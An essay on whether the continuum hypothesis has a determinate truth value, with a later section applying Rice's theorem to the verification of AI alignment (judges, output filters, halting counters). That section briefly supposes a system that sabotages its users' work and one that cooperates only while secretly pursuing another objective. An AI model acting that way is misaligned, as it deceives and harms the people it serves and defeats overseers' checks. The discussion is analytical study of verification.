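Set theorists who still hope to settle the continuum hypothesis (CH) accept everything Gödel and Cohen proved about it. They conclude that ZFC is missing axioms and that somebody should look for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* describes CH as one of the most central open problems in set theory. Anyone who agrees has to explain what would count as solving it, since it can't be proved from ZFC.

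### Gödel's search for new axioms

In 1939, soon after proving that CH holds in L, Gödel thought it very likely that the statement "every set belongs to L" was absolutely undecidable. He expected set theory to split in two over this statement, as geometry had split into Euclidean and non-Euclidean. By 1946, according to Koellner's *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*, he had almost reversed his view and thought that ZFC together with true axioms about the size of the universe of sets might decide every question in set theory.

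Gödel had a precedent in arithmetic for trying to settle CH with stronger axioms. The usual axioms for the whole numbers can't prove their own consistency, but anyone who accepts them has every reason to accept that they are consistent. A stronger theory that also deals with sets of whole numbers can prove it. That theory can't prove its own consistency, but a still stronger one can, and so on. Gödel hoped that large cardinal axioms would continue this series far enough to settle CH.

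In a 1947 paper on the continuum hypothesis, revised in 1964, Gödel distinguished two ways of justifying a new axiom. One is intrinsic justification, which draws out what the concept of set already contains. For example, the stages at which sets appear are supposed to go on without end, so no description should single out the universe of sets. Whatever is true of the whole universe should therefore already be true at some stage. Principles of this kind imply that inaccessible cardinals and some larger cardinals exist.

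An extrinsic justification for an axiom rests on the axiom's consequences. An axiom gains support if it gives short proofs of results that mathematicians could previously prove only with difficulty, or if it solves many problems in a field at once. Gödel thought an axiom could do so well by these standards that mathematicians would have to accept it "at least in the same sense as any well-established physical theory".

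All this explains how one might find the answer to CH, but not why there should be one. Gödel argued that if the concept of set is sound, it describes a well-determined reality in which CH is either true or false. Martin finds no other argument in Gödel's papers on CH that it has an answer, and wonders whether Gödel assumed what he needed, that some structure fits the concept. Feferman denied that any structure does, so the argument could hardly have persuaded him. The record of Gödel's programme supports it better than this argument does.

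Gödel had thought it absolutely undecidable whether every set lies in L, the constructible universe. In 1961 Dana Scott proved that if there is a measurable cardinal, then some sets lie outside L. Intrinsic justifications, which appeal to the concept of set itself, haven't settled the question. Koellner shows that the reflection principles of Gödel's time, on which truths about the universe of sets already hold at some stage, leave it undecided, and so do the stronger versions that William Tait developed later. The case for measurable cardinals depends much more on their consequences.

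### Projective determinacy

The precedent that Gödel's successors cite most often is a problem about measuring sets of real numbers. Lebesgue measure extends the idea of length from intervals to more complicated sets, but the axiom of choice implies that some sets are too irregular to have a measure. Early in the twentieth century, French and Russian analysts asked whether any projective sets lack a measure. Projective sets are built from closed sets, which are especially simple, by taking complements and projections (the shadow of a region of the plane on a line, for instance) finitely many times. In 1917 Nikolai Luzin showed that the simplest projective sets have a measure. He could not solve the general problem, and in 1925 he wrote that "one does not know and one will never know" the answer.

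ZFC doesn't settle whether every projective set is Lebesgue measurable. In L, some projective set is not measurable, while Solovay used forcing, starting from an inaccessible cardinal, to build a model in which every projective set is. So the problem once looked much as the continuum hypothesis does now.

The solution was projective determinacy, an axiom about infinite games. In each game, two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, producing a sequence that codes a real number. The first player wins if this number belongs to a given set A, and the second wins otherwise. According to the axiom, one of the players has a winning strategy whenever A is projective.

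We can use a game to show that if a projective set A has no measurable subset of positive measure, then A has measure zero. The first player spells out a number x between 0 and 1 in binary, one digit at a time, trying to make x a member of A. The second player tries to cover x with intervals. After the nth digit, she may name finitely many intervals of total length at most ε/4ⁿ, where ε is a small positive number fixed in advance.

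The first player can't have a winning strategy. The numbers that his strategy could produce would form a measurable part of A, which must have measure zero, so the second player could cover them all whatever moves he made. By projective determinacy, she therefore has a winning strategy. The first n digits can be chosen in only 2ⁿ ways, so the intervals she might name after the nth digit have total length at most 2ⁿ × ε/4ⁿ = ε/2ⁿ. The intervals she might name over the whole game cover A and have total length at most ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, A has measure zero. Every projective set splits into a measurable set and a remainder like A, so every projective set is measurable.

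This only helps if there is reason to believe projective determinacy, and Koellner thinks the case for it is compelling. Under the axiom, all projective sets have the regular behaviour that ZFC guarantees for the simplest ones. Some of the axiom's consequences were later proved in ZFC alone, much as experiments confirm the predictions of a good physical theory. The axiom also seems to settle every natural question about projective sets.

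Martin and John Steel proved that projective determinacy follows from the existence of infinitely many Woodin cardinals. In the other direction, Woodin showed that projective determinacy is equivalent to the existence, for each n, of a certain kind of model of ZFC with n Woodin cardinals. Projective determinacy is about games with real numbers, which have no obvious connection to huge cardinals. It also follows from theories that contradict one another. Foreman's axioms imply CH and the proper forcing axiom implies that CH is false, but both imply projective determinacy.

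This precedent is a problem for anyone who infers that CH has no answer from the fact that it is difficult, because Luzin drew a similar conclusion about his own problem. Someone who doubts large cardinals can reply that Luzin was right. Clarke-Doane suspects that projective determinacy may not be generally accepted among mathematicians with views about axioms, even if most of those who know the evidence accept it.

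In a less famous example, Richard Laver used one of the strongest known extensions of ZFC to prove a result about the periods of certain finite tables. According to Blue, in *What is it to be a solution to Cantor's Continuum Problem?*, nobody doubts the result, although it is not known whether ZFC alone is enough to prove it.

CH is harder than either of these problems. Given enough Woodin cardinals, forcing can't change the truth value of any statement about projective sets, but it can still make CH true or false. Koellner says that large cardinals settle, in a precise sense, all questions below the level of CH, and that they stop working exactly at CH, which Gödel had picked as his test case. CH also can't be inevitable in the way that projective determinacy seems to be, because some strong and natural theories imply CH and others imply its negation.

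### Woodin's two answers

In 2001 Woodin looked for an axiom that would settle CH as large cardinals had settled questions about projective sets. CH is equivalent to a statement about H(ω₂), the collection of sets that have at most ℵ₁ members, counting members of members and so on. He wanted the axiom to settle every statement about H(ω₂) in a way that forcing couldn't undo.

Woodin used a strong notion of consequence called Ω-logic. Roughly, a statement follows from a theory in Ω-logic if it is true wherever the theory is true, at any stage of any universe reachable by forcing. If there are enough Woodin cardinals, forcing can't change which statements follow from a theory in Ω-logic. A good axiom here is one that, in Ω-logic, is consistent and settles every statement about H(ω₂). Woodin showed that if the Strong Ω Conjecture also holds, there are good axioms and all of them imply that CH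 is false. One of them implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers.

A good axiom must refute CH. If CH were true, one could define within H(ω₂) which statements follow from which in Ω-logic. With a good axiom, the true statements about H(ω₂) are exactly those that follow from the axiom in Ω-logic. One could therefore define truth in H(ω₂) within H(ω₂) itself, which a theorem of Alfred Tarski rules out.

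In 2001 Woodin was not completely confident that this was the solution, but it convinced him that there was one. From about 2010 he worked on a very different argument, that CH is true. It starts from the fact that L is extremely well understood but too narrow to contain measurable cardinals. Woodin hopes to define a universe, Ultimate L, that can be analysed in as much detail as L but does not exclude large cardinals. CH would be true in it. Blue explains why this might settle CH itself and not just CH in one model. Given large enough cardinals, there is a single universe from which forcing can reach all the others in its family, and Ultimate L, if it exists, would be that universe.

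Blue reports two objections by Lingamneni. The first is that this solution changes the question, because it admits other universes in which CH is false. The second is that defenders of Ultimate L favor it for giving answers but don't explain what would make those answers correct. A number theorist must accept that the Riemann hypothesis might be false, however inconvenient that would be. If we may choose the universe that answers the most questions, it is hard to see what we could be wrong about.

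Blue replies that number theorists don't compare their theorems with the numbers themselves either. They count a statement as true when they have a proof, and set theorists can do the same. On this view, CH is an ordinary problem like the Riemann hypothesis, though Blue leaves open whether CH has a solution. This seems right, but number theorists already agree on what would count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whereas Blue lists seven kinds of proposed solution to CH, almost all of which contradict one another.

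A more modest kind of evidence also points against CH. The smallest number of measure-zero sets needed to cover the real line is uncountable and no larger than the number of reals. Set theorists study many such sizes, called cardinal characteristics, and the relations among them. If CH is true, these sizes are all the same and there is little left to study. *Cardinal Characteristics and Computability* (2025) suggests that one could take the richness of this theory as evidence against CH. Gödel's extrinsic standard favours fruitful axioms, but set theorists can study all these relations in models where CH fails without believing that CH is false, so the evidence is weak.

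We might expect a change of mind like Woodin's if CH has an answer and new theorems keep changing the evidence, but also if CH is indeterminate and different standards for choosing axioms favour different answers. At least some of the dispute can end, because both of his arguments depend on conjectures that somebody may prove or refute.

### Kreisel and second-order axioms

Georg Kreisel thought one could show that CH has a truth value without finding out what it is. According to Dean and Kurokawa's *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021), he made this argument in at least four publications written in the mid-1960s. The argument depends on a difference between two ways of stating the axioms of set theory.

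ZFC's separation axioms cover only the parts of a set that some formula describes, while the second-order version covers every part. Cohen's countable model M satisfies the ZFC axioms but not the second-order version, because it lacks most sets of whole numbers.

Any two structures that satisfy the second-order axioms of set theory have matching whole numbers. They also have matching sets of whole numbers, because each structure contains every possible set of them, and for the same reason they have matching sets of those sets. CH is only about these objects, so it is true in both structures or false in both. The second-order axioms therefore settle CH, although nobody knows which way. Euclid's parallel postulate is different, because the other axioms of geometry leave it open even in their second-order form.

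The usual reply is that the argument assumes what is in dispute. The second-order axioms mention "any part whatever" of a set, and Feferman doubted that there was a definite totality of all the parts of the set of whole numbers. If he was right, "any part whatever" has no definite range. We could let it range over the collections in M or those in M[G], and the second-order axioms would hold on either reading. Two people, one working within M and the other within M[G], could both check Kreisel's proof and find no error, but still disagree about CH. As Koellner notes, forcing can change what follows from what in second-order logic, whatever large cardinals one assumes.

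Kreisel's argument shows that CH has a truth value if the notion of an arbitrary subset is definite. Anyone who calls CH indefinite must therefore call that notion indefinite too. But the argument gives doubters no reason to think the notion is definite.

Kreisel also warned more generally against dismissing a concept because it first seems unclear. The first close look at a traditional notion, he wrote, almost always turns up unexpected ambiguities. The shock leads people to expect an endless series of them and to conclude that there is nothing behind the notion, but in many cases a few distinctions are enough to clear them up. One of his examples was the notion of a mechanical process, which people defined in apparently different ways but with the same results.

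### What the charge of vagueness needs

Woodin has demanded that people who call the continuum hypothesis vague support the claim with a theorem. The demand is fair if the claim rests only on intuition, but no theorem could show vagueness by itself. It would need a further premise linking some mathematical property to vagueness, and an opponent could reject that premise. Rathjen proved a theorem of roughly the kind Woodin demands, but it matters only to someone who already doubts that power sets are definite.

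In *CH and vagueness*, the logician Martin Davis (2014) asks which concept in CH is vague, much as Tennant had, and how the rest of mathematics could be unaffected by the vagueness. Someone who accepts Franzen's answer to Tennant could reply that most of mathematics doesn't depend on exactly which sets of real numbers there are. But then much ordinary mathematics is also about something indefinite, even if the indefiniteness does no harm there.

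Franzen also tried to explain what it means to suspect that CH is inherently vague. Replying to Tennant on 2 December 1997, he wrote that it means suspecting that no convincing principle will ever settle CH, because nothing in our picture of the world of sets settles it. The philosopher Penelope Maddy then recommended this to Tennant as a straightforward answer to his question about what the phrase meant. She added that he might object that this answer had nothing to do with vagueness or any other notion of meaning.

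That would be a good objection to the first half of Franzen's account. Someone could expect CH to remain unsettled forever just because people aren't clever enough to find the right axiom. Only the second half, about what our picture of sets contains, distinguishes a question with no definite answer from one that is too hard for people to answer.

Tennant also raised a problem for the view that CH is now too vague to have a truth value but that a new axiom could make it definite enough. If an axiom did this, the statement that mathematicians then proved or refuted would have a new sense, so they would be wrong to say that they had finally settled CH. Feferman avoided the problem by denying that new axioms could make CH definite.

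Koellner later examined five of Feferman's arguments, one of which relied on CH's absence from the list of million-dollar problems. In response, Koellner imagines offering the prize committee a statement about whole numbers equivalent to the consistency of ZFC with some very large cardinal. The committee might well have turned it down, since a positive answer would need new axioms and a debate about how to justify them. Feferman would still have counted the statement as definite, as he did all statements about whole numbers.

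A similar reply works against the argument that CH is indefinite because no remotely plausible axioms settle it. By Gödel's 1931 theorem, any reasonable list of axioms also leaves some statement about whole numbers unsettled. Such statements may be artificial, but Feferman didn't limit his confidence in arithmetic to natural statements.

Koellner concludes that the whole case rests on the bare intuition that our concept of a set of whole numbers isn't "clear enough to secure definiteness". He adds that this phrase is about as vague as a phrase can be. That is less damaging than it sounds, because vague words can have clear cases, as when "bald" is applied to a man with no hair. But if the case rests only on this intuition, the missing prize and the lack of an agreed axiom add little to it. Parsons (2016), in *Reply to Feferman, Koellner, Tait, and Sieg*, also criticises attempts to show by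 philosophical argument alone that CH has no determinate truth value.

### Clarke-Doane's three claims

In his 2013 paper, Clarke-Doane asks what it would take to get from undecidability to indeterminacy. People who doubt that CH has an answer usually think that something about it is special, since they don't have the same doubts about ordinary axioms. They need to establish three claims:

- CH is absolutely undecidable.
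- Typical axioms of mathematics are not absolutely undecidable.
- If a mathematical statement is absolutely undecidable, then it is indeterminate.

Whether these claims are true depends on what "absolutely undecidable" means. If it means that no plausible axioms prove or refute the statement, then the first claim begs the question, because the dispute is about whether any such axioms are plausible. In the 1970s the logician Keith Devlin found it plausible that every set belongs to L, which implies CH. Foreman finds his own axioms plausible, and they imply CH too, while Woodin defended principles that make it false.

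We could instead count which axioms mathematicians *deem* plausible. This makes the first claim easier to check, but the result depends on whom we ask. Most mathematicians probably couldn't list the axioms of a single system of set theory. If we ask them all, there may be no axioms that most of them find plausible, in which case every axiom is absolutely undecidable and the second claim fails. If we ask everyone who has a view about axioms, most of them won't know the arguments about CH, so their disagreement isn't evidence about whether it is determinate. If we ask only people who have studied the statement in question, we do find disagreement about CH, but we often find it about other axioms too, so the second claim is again doubtful. The third also fails, since the number of experts on each side depends on accidents such as who had graduate students.

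Clarke-Doane thinks "absolutely undecidable" best describes a statement that two cognitively flawless agents could disagree about. An agent is cognitively flawless about a statement if it sees every logical consequence, understands the relevant concepts, and is perfectly imaginative, sincere and attentive. The definition can't require knowing whether the statement is true, because flawless agents would then agree trivially.

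On this reading the first claim is plausible. The dispute between Woodin and someone who thinks that every set belongs to L doesn't seem to come from carelessness or bad logic, and it would probably continue even if both of them reasoned flawlessly.

The third claim also makes sense, for a reason that doesn't apply to the empirical sciences. Suppose two chemists in 1750 disagree about whether water is an element, and both reason perfectly from the evidence they have. Their question still has an answer. As in Hilary Putnam's account of reference, a causal chain connects their word "water" to the stuff in rivers and wells, and that stuff is a compound even though this isn't part of their concept of water. Sets don't cause anything, so no causal chain can connect the word "set" to one collection of objects rather than another. If our concept of set doesn't settle CH, nothing else seems able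 to. Disagreement between flawless agents would suggest that the concept doesn't settle it.

One could resist this last step, because Martin uses "implied by the concept" in a way that lets a concept imply a statement without anyone being able to know it. On that view, two flawless agents might disagree about CH even though their shared concept settles it. Clarke-Doane rightly finds it strange that mathematical truths might be so completely out of reach, but he doesn't prove that this is impossible.

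On this reading, the second claim fails badly. We think flawless agents could disagree about CH because mathematicians who seem competent and careful have disagreed about it. But such mathematicians have disagreed about almost every axiom. Michael Potter has challenged the axiom of choice. Hermann Weyl said that the least upper bound axiom, on which calculus depends, was false "in any wording". Edward Nelson, a Princeton mathematician, even rejected mathematical induction, the principle that if something is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every whole number. Nothing suggests that Nelson would have changed his mind if he had learned more logic or paid more attention.

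If the only evidence that Nelson made a mistake is that he rejected induction, then calling it a mistake assumes that induction is true. Clarke-Doane points out that mistakes are more likely to explain the dispute over CH than the dispute over induction. Someone might still refute the Strong Ω Conjecture or find a contradiction in Foreman's axioms, whereas most of the theorems relevant to induction seem to have been proved already.

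If we answer instead that Nelson merely meant something different by "whole number", we could equally say that Woodin and Foreman mean different things by "set". Nelson also thought that only his whole numbers existed, not that there were two kinds. And we can't dismiss his argument as philosophy while treating Woodin's as mathematics, because Woodin's early argument against CH also relied on a view about what sets are like.

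Clarke-Doane says we can either hold that every mathematical statement has a truth value, and accept that flawless thinkers could be wrong about most of mathematics, or treat nearly all interesting mathematics as indeterminate, including much of arithmetic. He recommends taking the second option seriously. A third possibility is to conclude that disagreement is a bad test of indeterminacy, since one sincere and competent dissenter makes a statement fail it. How often typical axioms fail this test is easy to overlook, because mathematicians have agreed to *use* induction and the least upper bound axiom regardless of philosophical doubts, and have made no such agreement about CH.

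### Hamkins's multiverse

Joel David Hamkins thinks people on both sides are waiting for the wrong kind of answer. On the usual view, there is a single universe of sets, in which CH is either true or false. Hamkins believes that there are many universes, each with its own concept of set, and that the models set theorists build by forcing show us real alternatives. According to a passage quoted in *Formalism 25* (2025), he thinks CH already has its answer, which is what set theorists have learned about where in this multiverse it holds and where it fails.

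Hamkins calls CH a switch because, starting from any universe, forcing can make it true, then false, and so on as many times as one likes. Some other statements can change only once. For example, if a universe contains a set outside L, so does every universe reached from it by forcing.

Hamkins also argues against the hope for a new axiom that settles CH. Ideally, everyone would find such an axiom obviously true. In 1986 Chris Freiling proposed one close to this ideal. Suppose we assign to each real number x a countable set f(x) of real numbers. Suppose we also throw two darts at random at the number line, and they land on x and y. Since f(x) is countable, the second dart will almost certainly miss it. It shouldn't matter which dart we threw first, so the first dart should miss f(y) as well. Freiling's axiom is that for every such assignment there are two numbers x and y, neither of which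 belongs to the other's set.

Freiling's axiom implies that CH is false, though it sounds harmless. If CH were true, we could order the real numbers so that each has only countably many others before it. Let f(x) be the set containing x and everything before x in this order. For any two real numbers, the earlier one belongs to the later one's set, so Freiling's axiom fails.

Few set theorists changed their minds about CH because of the dart argument. They had experience with universes in which CH is true, and they could see exactly how the intuition about darts fails there. Hamkins expects the same to happen to any other principle that decides CH, because learning that it decides CH will itself make people doubt that the principle is obvious.

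This is a good explanation of why Freiling's argument failed to persuade, and it may well apply to future arguments that rely on obviousness. It applies less well to extrinsic arguments. Nobody claimed that projective determinacy was obvious, and it won support through its consequences and its links to large cardinals.

It is also unclear whether our knowledge of forcing favours many universes over one. Someone who believes in a single universe can accept every theorem about where CH holds and where it fails as a theorem about models inside that universe. Clarke-Doane adds that if every consistent concept of set has its own universe, asking whether CH is *really* true is like asking whether a bank is really a monetary institution. On this view, CH would be unanswerable only in the way that a question containing an ambiguous word is, and it would have an answer once we specified a universe.

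*Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) describes MV, a formal theory of many universes. CH is true in some of its worlds and false in others. MV also has a global universe that lies behind all the worlds, where every set is countable. One can't even express CH there, since there are no uncountable sets to compare. So CH has no definitive answer in MV from either point of view. MV shows that the multiverse idea can be made exact, but it isn't independent evidence for that idea, because it was designed to reflect the independence of CH.

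Anyone who believes in many universes of sets must also say where the plurality ends. Forcing doesn't change the whole numbers, but by Gödel's theorem the axioms of arithmetic have many models too. Koellner rejects pluralism about arithmetic but leaves open whether it is right about CH. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) argues that this boundary is hard to defend. Harvey Friedman has found concrete arithmetical statements that we can decide only by using large cardinal axioms. If we need such remote axioms to find out what is true of the whole numbers, perhaps our idea of the whole numbers is less clear than we thought. Someone with Gödel's outlook would conclude instead that large cardinal axioms must be right or wrong, because statements about whole numbers are. Even then, by Levy and Solovay's result, the known large cardinal axioms would leave CH open.

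## What algorithmic undecidability theorems say about alignment

Several authors have proved that no algorithm can decide, for every AI system, whether it is aligned. They mostly rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, which builds on Alan Turing's work on programs that never stop. These proofs are about algorithmic undecidability, not independence from a set of axioms. So even if the independence theorems make the continuum hypothesis (CH) suspect, these proofs don't give the same reason to think that alignment is an unclear notion.

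### Rice's theorem

Some programs eventually halt and others run forever. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, which will happen. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, sketches the proof. If a program could determine this, we could use it to write a program H that takes the text of any program, runs forever if that program would halt when given its own text, and halts if it wouldn't. Given its own text, H would halt exactly if it doesn't halt, which is impossible.

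The same problem affects questions about what a program outputs. Suppose we had a checker that could determine, for any program, whether it ever outputs a forbidden string, such as the code to a bank vault. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, we could write a new program q that ignores its own input, runs p on x without printing anything, and then prints the forbidden string. Since q prints the string exactly when p halts on x, we could find out whether p halts by applying the checker to the text of q. But no algorithm can solve the halting problem for every p and x, so no such checker exists.

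Rice's theorem extends this to every property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. To prove it, we compare a program that runs forever without printing anything with a program g, chosen so that exactly one of the two has the property. We let q run p on x silently and then behave like g. If p halts on x, q has the same outputs as g, and otherwise q runs forever without printing anything. So if we could determine whether q has the property, we could determine whether p halts on x.

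The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text or construction. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of having at most 100 states, which one can check by counting.

### Alignment as a property of outputs

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume we already have a judge, a program that takes an input and an AI system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. Some systems are aligned and others are not, so by Rice's theorem no program can determine for every system whether it is aligned.

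They also give a more direct argument. Suppose a verifier worked for every system. Somebody could then build a system that runs a copy of the verifier on the system's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the system outputs something unacceptable, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it outputs only acceptable things. The verdict is wrong in both cases.

In their formal proof, the new program is aligned if p halts and misaligned if p runs forever. This works only if a system that never answers counts as misaligned. The argument about the forbidden string reverses the two cases, because a program that never answers never outputs the string. The conclusion is the same, but one has to decide whether a system that never answers is aligned before starting the proof.

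Melo and colleagues don't conclude that aligned AI is impossible. They propose starting from a finite set of simple models that provably satisfy the judge, together with operations that provably preserve this property. Engineers could combine these to build an endless list of provably aligned systems. But finding such operations may be difficult. For example, suppose the judge accepts any output that differs from the input by at most one letter. Two systems could each pass, but feeding the output of one into the other might change two letters.

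Their simplest construction is a filter. If a system always halts, one can run the judge on each output before releasing it, and replace anything the judge rejects with a stock answer the judge accepts. The filtered system is aligned by the judge's standard, whatever the original was like, but it may be useless, since a system that always gives the stock answer also passes. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is then defining the judge, which is where any unclarity in "alignment" would matter.

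The filter needs an output to examine, but a system stuck in a loop may never produce one. A language model produces text one piece at a time and might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers limit the number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly can still run forever. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests a counter that forces the whole agent to stop. It adds that the counter makes alignment decidable but does not make the agent aligned.

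### Hard to check and impossible to check

How much of this applies to real systems depends on how they are built. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, considers two cases. The first is a feed-forward network, in which numbers pass through a series of layers without any loops. In the common ReLU type, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so it is easy to check a simple requirement such as "the output never exceeds 1". Checking every possible pattern of zeros always gives the right answer, but it can be slow because n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking such requirements is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every network would also give fast methods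 for a large family of famous problems, and most computer scientists think no such methods exist.

In the second case, the architecture is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough memory and time. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are Turing-complete if their arithmetic has unlimited precision or if they can write out an unlimited number of intermediate steps. Rice's theorem then applies, so no method, however slow, works for every system.

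A language model in actual use has finite precision and a limit on how much text it can take in, so it has finitely many possible inputs. In principle one could test them all, but in practice there are too many. If each character takes eight bits, there are about 10⁹⁶ possible prompts of forty characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The number of possible inputs is enough to explain why nobody has checked them all, without Rice's theorem.

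In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Agarwal also argues that no method of verification can be reliable, fully general and fast all at once. But two of the argument's conditions contradict each other. One is that alignment depends only on what a system computes, as Rice's theorem requires. The other is that two systems that compute exactly the same thing can differ in alignment. The evidence for the second condition is mainly about systems that behave alike in training but differently elsewhere, so they don't compute the same thing.

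The hardness results need only the first condition, so they still hold. But the flaw shows how easy it is to confuse two notions of alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses "inner alignment" to mean closing the gap between the objective that a trained system pursues internally and the one that its training rewards. Melo and colleagues use the same term for a property of inputs and outputs. This difference in usage is better evidence that the word needs care than any undecidability theorem is.

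### Why undecidability doesn't make alignment unclear

All these proofs start from an exactly defined property. Melo and colleagues need a judge that returns "true" or "false" for every input and output. Gumbau Mezquita defines an alignment property as a set of computable functions, so every program either computes a function in the set or doesn't. Agarwal says that nobody has an agreed formal definition of alignment, then supposes one and asks whether anyone could verify that a system meets it. If a program could be neither aligned nor misaligned, "Is this program aligned?" would have no correct answer for a checker to find.

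Rice's theorem also applies to properties that nobody finds unclear. Melo and colleagues give the example of whether a program ever outputs the letter X. If undecidability were a sign of an unclear concept, we would have to call "outputs the letter X" unclear.

Alignment could still be vague, and the definition used in the theorem could be just one way of making it exact. The theorem would hold for any other exact definition, provided it describes a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. We should therefore expect the same undecidability theorem whether alignment is clear or vague, so the theorem is no evidence either way.

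Other authors also treat the two issues separately. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment is not well defined and, separately, that it isn't solvable even where somebody has specified it. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list Rice's theorem among the limits on what we can deduce. Elsewhere they ask how to define alignment for people whose short-term and long-term values conflict, which Rice's theorem doesn't help answer.

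Limits on evidence are a separate issue. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers hypotheses about a system's alignment that predict exactly the same observable behaviour under a given set of tests. Evaluators could not tell these hypotheses apart with any amount of data from those tests, just as the family can't tell which twin committed the murder. The evaluators might need a different kind of evidence, such as a look inside the system.

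### A single statement and a class of questions

Algorithmic undecidability can only apply to infinitely many questions, unlike the independence of CH, which is about one statement. Poonen explains that if a single yes-or-no question has an answer, either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. The same reasoning works for any finite list of questions. An appendix to the physics paper *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) points out that a list of n questions has only 2ⁿ possible sets of answers, and some program prints the right one. So "Is this particular system aligned?" can't be algorithmically undecidable, however hard it is to answer.

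The two kinds of undecidability are connected, though. Suppose ZFC could prove or refute every statement of the form "program q never outputs a forbidden string", and proved only true ones. Then a program could check any such statement by listing the theorems of ZFC until it reached the statement or its negation. Rice's theorem rules out such a program. Some of these statements must therefore be independent of ZFC, and Poonen shows that infinitely many are.

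For example, let q search through everything that follows from ZFC and print the forbidden string if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, q never prints the string, but ZFC can't prove that q never prints it, because ZFC can't prove its own consistency. If what ZFC proves about whole numbers is true, it also can't prove that q does print the string.

Even so, the question about q has an answer. If q ever printed the string, we could prove it by running q until it did. So if ZFC can't prove that a program prints the string, the program never does. A program whose safety is independent of ZFC in this way is therefore safe. Poonen uses the same reasoning for an equation that has no whole-number solutions, although ZFC can't prove that it has none. Nothing similar works for CH, since no finite computation would expose a counterexample. Even Feferman would have counted the question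 about q as definite, since it can be restated as a question about whole numbers.

### What one can still check

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct answer for every program, but allows one that sometimes answers "don't know". Such a checker could approve any program whose text contains no command for printing, since a program that can't print anything can't print a forbidden string. It would never approve a harmful program, though it would also fail to approve many harmless ones.

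Agarwal describes other compromises. One can accept a slow method, verify a system only for a limited range of inputs, or settle for statistical evidence. If a system passes 3,000 tests on randomly chosen inputs without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand inputs of that kind. These tests provide little evidence about rare inputs or inputs chosen to cause a failure.

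A system that can carry out any computation can still be proven to obey some restrictions. Suppose a system runs any program that users give it, and a filter stops it just before it would complete a forbidden string. It can still carry out any computation, as long as it writes its results in a code that avoids the string. It is easy to prove that the system never outputs the string, even though nobody can predict, for every program a user might supply, whether the system will ever finish running it. Yet some authors write as if a powerful enough system must be impossible to certify. Gumbau Mezquita says that no algorithm can certify the safety of a system expressive enough to be a genuine AGI (an AI with general intelligence). *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that powerful enough AI models will be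 unpredictable.

Gumbau Mezquita also objects that restricting AI to finite systems that halt, as Melo and colleagues recommend, allows checking only one finite system at a time, so a system that rewrites itself may become one that nobody has checked. This worry is reasonable, but engineers can limit what a system may rewrite. A system that can change everything except its output filter still never outputs the forbidden string. Gumbau Mezquita would count this limit as giving up some generality, but that may be worthwhile.

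### What an independence result for alignment would look like

Gödel and Cohen described two models of ZFC, one in which CH is true and one in which it is false. The nearest equivalent for alignment would be two exact definitions that classify every accepted case the same way but classify a disputed case differently. None of the papers above looks for such a pair or makes this comparison with independence.

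The two definitions of inner alignment suggest a candidate. On the first, a system is aligned if its output is acceptable for every input. On the second, it must also pursue the objective its developers intended. Both count a helpful assistant with the intended objective as aligned and a system that sabotages its users' work as misaligned. But a system that has some other objective, and finds for every input that cooperating is the best way to pursue it, is aligned on the first definition and misaligned on the second.

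A pair like this would show that the accepted cases don't settle the disputed one, so people who agree about all the accepted cases could still disagree about it without having made a mistake. But such pairs are too easy to find. Given any list of cases, one can take a definition that fits them and change how it classifies a system that isn't on the list. The result is interesting only if both definitions are reasonable accounts of what people meant. There is also no agreed list of cases to fill the role of ZFC, and someone who favours the second definition might reject any list that didn't settle the disputed case.

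Even a convincing pair of definitions wouldn't show that the disputed case has no answer. The word might have two meanings, or people might have overlooked something that favours one definition. One could look for further cases on which people agree, just as Gödel looked for new axioms. For instance, engineers who plan to modify a system have a reason to care about its objective as well as its present behaviour, because two systems that behave identically now may behave very differently after the same modification.

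## Past disputes that ended, and how they ended

People in a long dispute usually can't tell whether their question is open or indeterminate. It is often easier to tell once the dispute has ended, because how it ended depends partly on what kept it going.

### Fermat's last theorem

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994.

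Fermat's claim was already clear, but mathematicians lacked a method for proving it. A counterexample would have consisted of four whole numbers that anyone could have checked by multiplication, in 1637 as easily as in 1994. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey and Kenneth Ribet connected the problem with elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ). Ribet showed that a counterexample would yield an elliptic curve without a property called modularity. Wiles, with Richard Taylor's help on one step, proved that all the relevant curves have that property, so there is no counterexample. According to Physics World, Wiles won the Abel Prize in 2016 for developing the many new tools that the proof required. Fermat couldn't have stated this argument, because most of the concepts in it are less than two hundred years old.

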